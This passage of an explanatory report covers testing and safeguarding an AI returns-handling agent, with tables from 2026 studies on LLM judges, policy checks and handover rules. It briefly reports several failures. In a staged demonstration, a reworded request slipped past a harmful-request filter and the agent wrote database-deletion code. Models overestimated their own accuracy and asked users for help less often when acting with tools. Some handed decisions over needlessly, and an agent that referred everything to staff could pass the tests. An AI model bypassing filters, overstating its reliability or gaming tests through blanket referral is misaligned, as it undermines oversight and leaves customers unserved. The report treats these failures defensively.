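Some requirements concern what the agent tells the customer, and a person or a language model has to judge those. For each test, Liu and colleagues list what the reply must contain and must avoid, so the judge doesn't have to work out how the rules combine. The list can allow several ways of handling a request, such as a partial answer, a clarifying question or a transfer to staff.

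To measure how much this helps, they had people label 200 replies, of which 115 contained an error. They then gave the same replies to Gemini 3 Flash, once with all of the company's rules and once with the list. Four other models also judged the replies with the list:

| Judge | What it received | Agreement with people | Errors missed, of 115 | False alarms, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | All the rules | 56.5% | 85 | 2 |
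| Gemini 3 Flash | The list | 80.5% | 35 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The list | 83.0% | 32 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | The list | 81.0% | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | The list | 81.0% | 0 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The list | 87.0% | 16 | 10 |

Gemini 3 Flash missed far fewer errors with the list, but it still missed 30%. It probably missed so many more without the list because it had to combine the rules itself, which is the same difficulty the chatbot faces.

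The agreement figures don't show whether a model tends to miss errors or raise false alarms, which matters in practice. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people equally often, but GPT-5.5 found every error and raised twice as many false alarms as DeepSeek-V3.2. If a person had to confirm every failure GPT-5.5 reported, they would have to read 153 of the 200 replies.

False alarms make up a larger share of reported failures when the agent rarely fails. Suppose it fails 30 conversations out of 1,000, and Gemini 3 Flash judges all 1,000 with the list. At the audit's error rates, the judge would find about 21 of the 30 failures and wrongly report about 46 of the 970 correct conversations, so about two out of three reported failures would be false. The shop should therefore use code to check amounts and records, use the model only to judge the text, and have people label a sample of its own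 conversations to measure how often the judge is wrong.

The lists can contain mistakes too. Two language models reviewed 120 of them and agreed on every one, but they agreed on only 80.8% of 120 samples from the earlier step, which breaks rules into their parts. The two models could also agree on a wrong answer if both make the same mistake.

### When the policy doesn't settle the case

Sometimes a tester writing the expected result finds that the policy allows more than one. A team can find such cases before the agent serves customers by having two employees separately work out the refund for each row. Even the 69 tests that cover every triple are few enough for this. If the employees' amounts differ and neither made an arithmetic error, the policy has a gap.

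The tester should ask whoever is responsible for the returns policy which amount is correct. If the tester chose the more plausible amount instead, the test would reward an agent for making the same guess. Until that person decides, the expected final state is no refund and one open case for staff. The list for the reply would require the agent to say that a colleague will decide and forbid it from promising an amount.

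An agent that referred every return to staff would pass all of these tests. Each test therefore needs a paired test in which the policy does give an answer, such as the same return with a euro card, no promotion and a single parcel delivered last week. In the paired test, the agent should issue the refund itself.

Once the shop has decided, the tester replaces the open case with the chosen amount and adds the decision to the written policy. If the decision is only in the test, the agent has no access to it.

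### Finding the conditions responsible

Suppose that the agent refunds $57.60 in the worked return instead of $52.80. The tester can use delta debugging, removing one complication at a time. If the agent still makes the same mistake, the simpler version replaces the old one. If it succeeds, the tester undoes the change:

| Change | Correct refund | Agent's refund | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|
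| Remove the promotion | $66.00 | $72.00 | keeps the change |
| Return the whole order | $165.00 | $180.00 | keeps the change |
| Deliver everything in one parcel on 10 June | $165.00 | $165.00 | undoes it |
| Pay with a euro card | 150 euros | 150 euros | undoes it |

The agent converts at today's rate only when a dollar card and several parcels occur together. The promotion and the partial return did not contribute to the error. The developers can now look for the link between parcels and exchange rates. A test with only these two conditions is also much shorter than the original row.

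Keeping the successful simplifications matters when a row contains two separate faults. If the tester restored the full row each time, removing any one condition could still leave one of the faults in place. The test would then fail after every change, and no condition would appear necessary.

A change can also alter more than the tester intended. If a single parcel had been delivered on 26 May, the return window would have closed and the agent would have been right to refuse. When Liu and colleagues reduce a request to a single rule, they discard the simpler version if it still involves another rule, changes the situation too much or no longer sounds like something a customer would ask.

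The team should keep both the short version and the original row and rerun them whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Varying the products and prices makes it harder for a developer to fix only the exact case in the test.

A single new failure may be due to chance, so Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. He estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. In his experiments, which covered three scenarios and five models, checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it was sufficient reduced the number of runs by 78%.

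The cost depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj calculates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per run. But his own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price the same check would cost about $150. At the 44 cents per run assumed for the shop, it would cost $2,200.

### Comparing the tests with real requests

A team can judge its finished tests by their combinatorial coverage, the share of all pairs or triples of values that the tests contain. To compare the tests with real traffic, the team can label each logged request with the values on its list and count the combinations in the logs too.

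A team can calculate the result as a share of combinations or as a share of requests, and the two figures may differ widely. In the earlier example of correlated conditions, 1% of requests had a foreign currency but no cross-border tax. Tests that lack this case still contain three of the four combinations of currency and tax, or 75%, and those three account for 99% of requests. The 99% figure estimates how many customers will bring a combination that was tested. The 75% figure shows more clearly that a case is missing, so the team should look at both.

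If a combination appears in the logs but not in the tests, the team should add it to the tests. A combination that appears in the tests but never in a year of logs may just be rare, or it may be impossible, in which case the list needs another rule to exclude it.

The labels have to be accurate. If a language model labels each of 20 conditions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right for only 36% of requests. Code can read the currency, dates and number of parcels directly from the database, so the model only has to label the conditions that appear in the customer's messages. The logs already exist, so the comparison requires no new runs of the agent. Bhardwaj makes the same point about recorded runs, and argues that they can also be used to check relations between runs.

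To find conditions missing from its list, the team can review requests that were labeled as completely ordinary but ended in a complaint or an escalation. If several of these requests have something else in common, that shared condition probably belongs on the list.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure a safety benchmark's completeness without a fixed list. They turn the benchmark's existing cases into short rules, add these to the agent's instructions, and then run newly generated cases. If the agent still does something unsafe, they count the case as one the benchmark didn't cover. Across three benchmarks and 12 simulated environments, they counted more than 20% of the new cases as uncovered. The share grew as they generated more cases, so they don't claim to have found every gap. Some of these cases may reflect weaknesses in the agents more than gaps in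 the benchmarks, because an agent can fail to follow a suitable rule in its instructions. The main experiments used small models from 2024.

The tests that developers write for their own agents leave much larger gaps. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents, mostly for programming or research. They looked at the code that handles the language model's output, for example by checking a proposed action or passing it to a tool. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44.27% of the lines in this code. When the researchers introduced small faults into it, the tests caught 33.60%.

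Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 points where this code makes a decision:

| Kind of decision | Share for which tests tried every outcome |
|---|---|
| All 700 | 25.57% |
| Enforcing a policy | 50.00% |
| Handling a tool action | 38.18% |
| Recovering from an error | 17.65% |
| Coordinating the agent's steps | 14.29% |

The tests tried none of the possible outcomes for half of the 700 decisions. These figures measure each decision separately, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the tests had tried two unusual outcomes together. The decisions with the least coverage also depend most on what happened earlier in the run, so combinations of events are likely to matter for them.

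The averages combine very different results. The tests for Kimi Code, a programming agent, ran 92.83% of the relevant lines, while those for RD-Agent, a research agent, ran 5.39%. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable helpers that create realistic model replies, tool results and earlier steps, which let a developer set up an unusual situation without building it from scratch. A returns team needs the same kind of helper to create orders, deliveries and payments from a row of values. The researchers' own test generator, which follows the same principle, found 122 bugs in the agents' code, 88 of them previously unknown.

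## What protects against combinations that were never tested?

Even if the shop tests every triple of its 20 conditions, about 1.6% of requests, or roughly 8,000 returns a year, will have four or more conditions. The shop can reduce the number of conditions the agent has to combine, hand untested combinations to staff, and limit the cost of a wrong refund.

### Taking the calculation away from the agent

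In the return example, the agent had to choose a price, an exchange rate and a start date for the return window. The shop could instead give it a refund tool that takes an order number and a list of items and works out all three in ordinary code. The agent then can't use the wrong day's exchange rate, because the tool does the conversion. The agent still has to identify the right order and item.

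A programmer who turns a written policy into code has to make decisions that the policy can leave open. One is the order of the steps, for example checking the return window, then taking the sale-day price, then converting at the original rate. Another is which rule applies when two conflict, such as whether a customer can return a faulty item after the window closes. The programmer may still guess, but the code applies the same guess to every customer, and anyone can find it there.

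The shop can also split some requests into parts. If 20 conditions fall into two groups of ten that don't affect each other, there are 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 combinations to consider instead of 1,048,576. This works only if neither part changes anything that the other depends on. Returning a coat and updating a phone number are separate, but changing the size and the delivery address of one order may not be.

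The refund code still has to handle every combination, and it can have interaction faults just as the ventilator did. But if the date and exchange rates are among its inputs, the same inputs always give the same refund, so one run of each test is enough. At a millisecond per calculation, testing all 1,048,576 combinations would take about 17 minutes, whereas running the agent once on each would take a year and cost $461,000. With 40 conditions, testing the code on every combination would take 35 years, so the shop would go back to a covering array. The evidence for the interaction rule comes from this kind of software.

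The tests still need correct answers. The shop could use its test oracle, the program that supplies those answers, as the refund tool. But the program couldn't then check its own output, so someone would have to write a second version from the policy.

If the shop can't replace a tool, it can add code that checks each call before the tool runs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) did this for a simulated airline whose booking software doesn't enforce the airline's cancellation rules. The code compares each change with the rules and the current database before the change goes through. If the change breaks a rule, the agent gets an ordinary error message and can try something else.

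Such checks can help. *NOMOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, though that model is now several generations old. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that when agents broke a rule, blocking the action improved compliance without reducing task success.

The rules take work to write. *LEANGUARD* (2026) needed 45 rules for the 43 tools of a simulated retailer, airline and telecom company. Software drafted the rules from the companies' policies, and people corrected them. They cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two are stricter than the policies, so they can block actions that the policies allow.

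### A jump from 52.6% to 88.5%

Explicit policies can also help when they remain in the agent's instructions. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) tested an IBM agent on 26 tasks, mostly questions about hiring data, and ran each task three times. A language model judged 52.6% of the agent's answers correct without added policies and 88.5% with five.

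Those figures come from the measure with the largest gain. The agent's final benchmark score rose from 46.2% to 78.2%, or from 36 to 61 successful runs out of 78. Of the 25 additional successes, 15 came from five tasks in which the agent had to recognise that it couldn't answer the question with its tools.

None of the five policies moved a calculation into code. One listed the questions the tools couldn't answer, and another warned the agent about 19 unreliable tools. A third told the agent to divide the total number of candidates by the number of job openings when a user asked for an average, but the model still had to do the division.

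The policies also addressed failures that had occurred on the same 26 tasks, and Shlomov and colleagues report no results on new ones. The study therefore shows that a clear instruction can fix a known failure. The researchers didn't vary the number of conditions in a task, so the study provides little evidence about combinations that nobody has seen cause a failure.

### Handing untested combinations to staff

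The shop could count the conditions in each request and send it to a person if the count exceeds the size of the groups it has tested. With 20 independent conditions, each present in 5% of 500,000 requests a year, the workload would be:

| Groups tested | Tests | Requests that go to staff | Share of traffic | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8 | Three or more conditions | 7.5% | 103 |
| Triples | 69 | Four or more | 1.6% | 22 |
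| Groups of four | 175 | Five or more | 0.26% | 4 |

Testing triples instead of pairs costs about $4,000 more and avoids nearly 30,000 handovers a year. If each handover takes $5 of staff time, that saves about $149,000 a year. Testing larger groups can therefore pay for itself even when the agent passes every test.

The averages don't show when the extra work would arrive. In the earlier example of a busy period and a quiet one, a shop that had tested only pairs of conditions would hand over 21% of requests to staff in the busy period and 0.7% in the quiet one, so most of the extra work would come when staff had the least time.

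Real traffic may also be less favourable than the model assumes. Nearly half of the chatbot exchanges that Liu and colleagues labelled involved more than one policy. A company that had tested its policies only one at a time would have to hand over all of those exchanges.

### What the count can miss

The system has to detect the conditions correctly. If it misses each one 10% of the time, it will recognise all three conditions in only 0.9³ = 73% of the requests that have exactly three, and the agent will handle the rest. False alarms cause unnecessary handovers. A system that never misses a condition but wrongly reports each absent one 1% of the time would raise handovers from 7.5% to about 11% of traffic.

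For conditions that appear only in the customer's messages, the shop could use a language model to answer one narrow question at a time and ordinary code to combine the answers, as *SCOPE* (2026) does.

A condition that isn't on the list isn't counted. If the list leaves out gift cards, a return paid partly by gift card and partly by dollar card appears to have only one complication, so the agent will handle it as an ordinary foreign-currency return.

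Counting only the conditions that are present also misses failures that depend on a condition being absent. For example, one of the four-test pairwise sets described earlier never included a split shipment in a foreign currency while the promotion was still running. The agent would keep that request because it has only two complications.

One passed test doesn't prove that a combination is safe either. Even after 150 passes in a row, the failure rate could still be about 2%. For a pair that occurs 1,250 times a year, that would mean 25 wrong refunds a year. The shop should therefore record how many times the agent has passed each combination, and require more passes where mistakes are expensive.

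Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) found in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* that timing also matters. They used a language model to label simulated retail conversations as simple or complex after each customer message. Complex conversations went to a stricter version of the agent rather than to a person. The stricter version could discuss conflicting instructions with the customer and had to recheck every change to the shop's records before making it.

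An earlier audit had found that 61 of the 114 tasks involved conflicting or interdependent demands. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved in at least three of four runs, before and after the researchers added the stricter version:

| Agent and simulated customer | The 61 conflict tasks | The other 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
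| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

In the first of these setups, only 21 of the 61 conflict tasks reached the stricter version. In most of those conversations, the conflict appeared after the opening request, for example when the agent looked up an order or the customer changed an instruction. The shop should therefore recount the conditions before each refund or change, not just when the customer first writes.

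The loss of 12 tasks in the ChatGPT setup is hard to explain, because Chen, Liu and Yu report that only conflict tasks went to the stricter version. The other 53 tasks should have run much as before. If chance can cause a loss that large, gains of four to eight tasks are weak evidence that the method works.

### What happens after the handover

A handover to a person can preserve quality if it comes early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on this from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Of 11,069 chats that an agent handled under supervision, 44.1% went to a person because the request exceeded the agent's abilities, and 8.6% because the customer had become frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors took over another 12.3% on their own initiative.

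The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

| Reason for handover | Extra time | Repeat contacts | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the agent's abilities | 19.1% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Frustrated or doubtful customer | 40.8% | up 6 percentage points | down 0.93 |

The handovers prompted by customer frustration usually came later in the chat, and staff put less effort into them. Those customers may also have had harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Still, it supports handing a request to staff as soon as the system finds an untested combination, instead of waiting for the customer to complain.

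If the policy doesn't cover the combination, the person who takes over can't settle it alone either, and has to ask whoever is responsible for the policy.

### Can the agent tell when to hand over?

The agent could also decide for itself, which would not require a list of conditions. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out when it should. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a mistake, and c_l the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and handing over costs c_l, so the agent should hand over if

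p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If handing a case to staff costs $5 and a mistake costs $20, the agent should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $1,000, it needs to be at least 99.5% likely to be right. If the mistake would be a $4.80 overpayment, it costs less than the handover, so on cost alone the agent should always act.

Models don't follow this rule consistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Two models tended to act once that accuracy exceeded about 54%, while four preferred to hand the decision over even at 91%. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons.

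GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when the researchers told it that a mistake cost four times as much as a handover and let it reason for longer. But the model also had the accuracy figure, which a shop doesn't have for a combination it has never tested.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) found that models also ask for help less often when they act than when they judge a proposed action. Ten models judged whether an agent should go ahead in 48 scenarios, then carried out the same tasks with tools. All ten asked the user less often with tools, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell furthest, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two versions of the test differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a shop shouldn't rely on an agent's answers about what it would do.

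When a written rule determined the right choice, three of the models chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time. "Hand over any return with four or more of these conditions" is therefore a better instruction than "hand over if you are unsure". Having code make the final decision is better still. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) can use a model's signals to propose a handover, but a fixed rule determines whether it happens.

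### Limiting the damage

Some mistakes will get past both the tests and the handover rule. Limits on the agent's actions can reduce the harm from these mistakes, even if nobody foresaw the combination that caused them.

Blocking forbidden actions, the most obvious safeguard, prevents only some failures. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 165 of the 555 tasks explicitly forbid something, such as calling a particular tool or changing a particular record. In 2,640 trials of these tasks across 16 systems, agents respected all the prohibitions 91.2% of the time but completed the task correctly only 66.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions.

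Respecting every prohibition isn't enough to succeed, since an agent that does nothing also respects them all. In 644 trials, the agent broke no prohibition but still failed. Even if blocking had turned the other 232 failures into successes, the success rate would have risen only from 66.8% to 75.6%.

In another example from *CRM-Agent-Bench*, an agent processed the same $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, choice of action and order of actions all passed the checks. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

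A cap on refunds has a similar weakness. The shop could block any refund above the amount the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds, and require approval for refunds above $100. This would stop the agent from refunding $5,760 by misplacing a decimal point, but a refund of $57.60 instead of $52.80 would go through. If the agent made that error on a pair of conditions that occurs 1,250 times a year, the shop would lose $6,000. The loss would add only about $16 to an average day's refunds, so a cap on the daily total probably wouldn't stop it either.

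Actions that the shop can undo, such as issuing a return label, need less protection than permanent ones, such as revealing a customer's address. Agents don't reliably distinguish between the two. In Pochampally's tests, models chose to go ahead less often when an action was irreversible, but the drop ranged from 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model.

The shop should therefore mark irreversible actions in code and require a person's approval for them. The IBM agent has a similar feature, which pauses the agent before it uses any tool on a list. In a staged demonstration, a reworded request got past a filter for harmful requests, and the agent wrote code to delete a database. The system then paused until a person approved the deletion. But requiring approval for every refund would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

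If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours before paying it, it can cancel about 1,400 refunds when it discovers a fault. Customers have to wait a day longer, and the delay helps only if the shop checks for mistakes during that time. For example, a program could recalculate the day's refunds overnight and hold any refund whose amount differs from the agent's figure.

Gradual release limits how many customers a new fault can affect. If the agent handles 10% of requests in its first month, it will receive about 4,200 requests. As with the pilot, that number is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones, since any given triple of conditions still has a 59% chance of not appearing.

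Random review has the same problem. If staff check 1% of refunds, they have only a 47% chance of checking any refund with a given triple in a year. It is better to hold the first refund with each triple until someone has checked it. There are 1,140 triples, so this takes at most 1,140 reviews, or $5,700 at $5 each. If a combination always fails, this review would catch it before the shop pays the first wrong refund.

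If the agent fails on a combination only one time in five, a single review will probably miss the problem. Reviewing the first 14 refunds for each triple would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but would take up to 15,960 reviews and cost about $80,000. The shop could reserve this many reviews for conditions that can lead to expensive mistakes.
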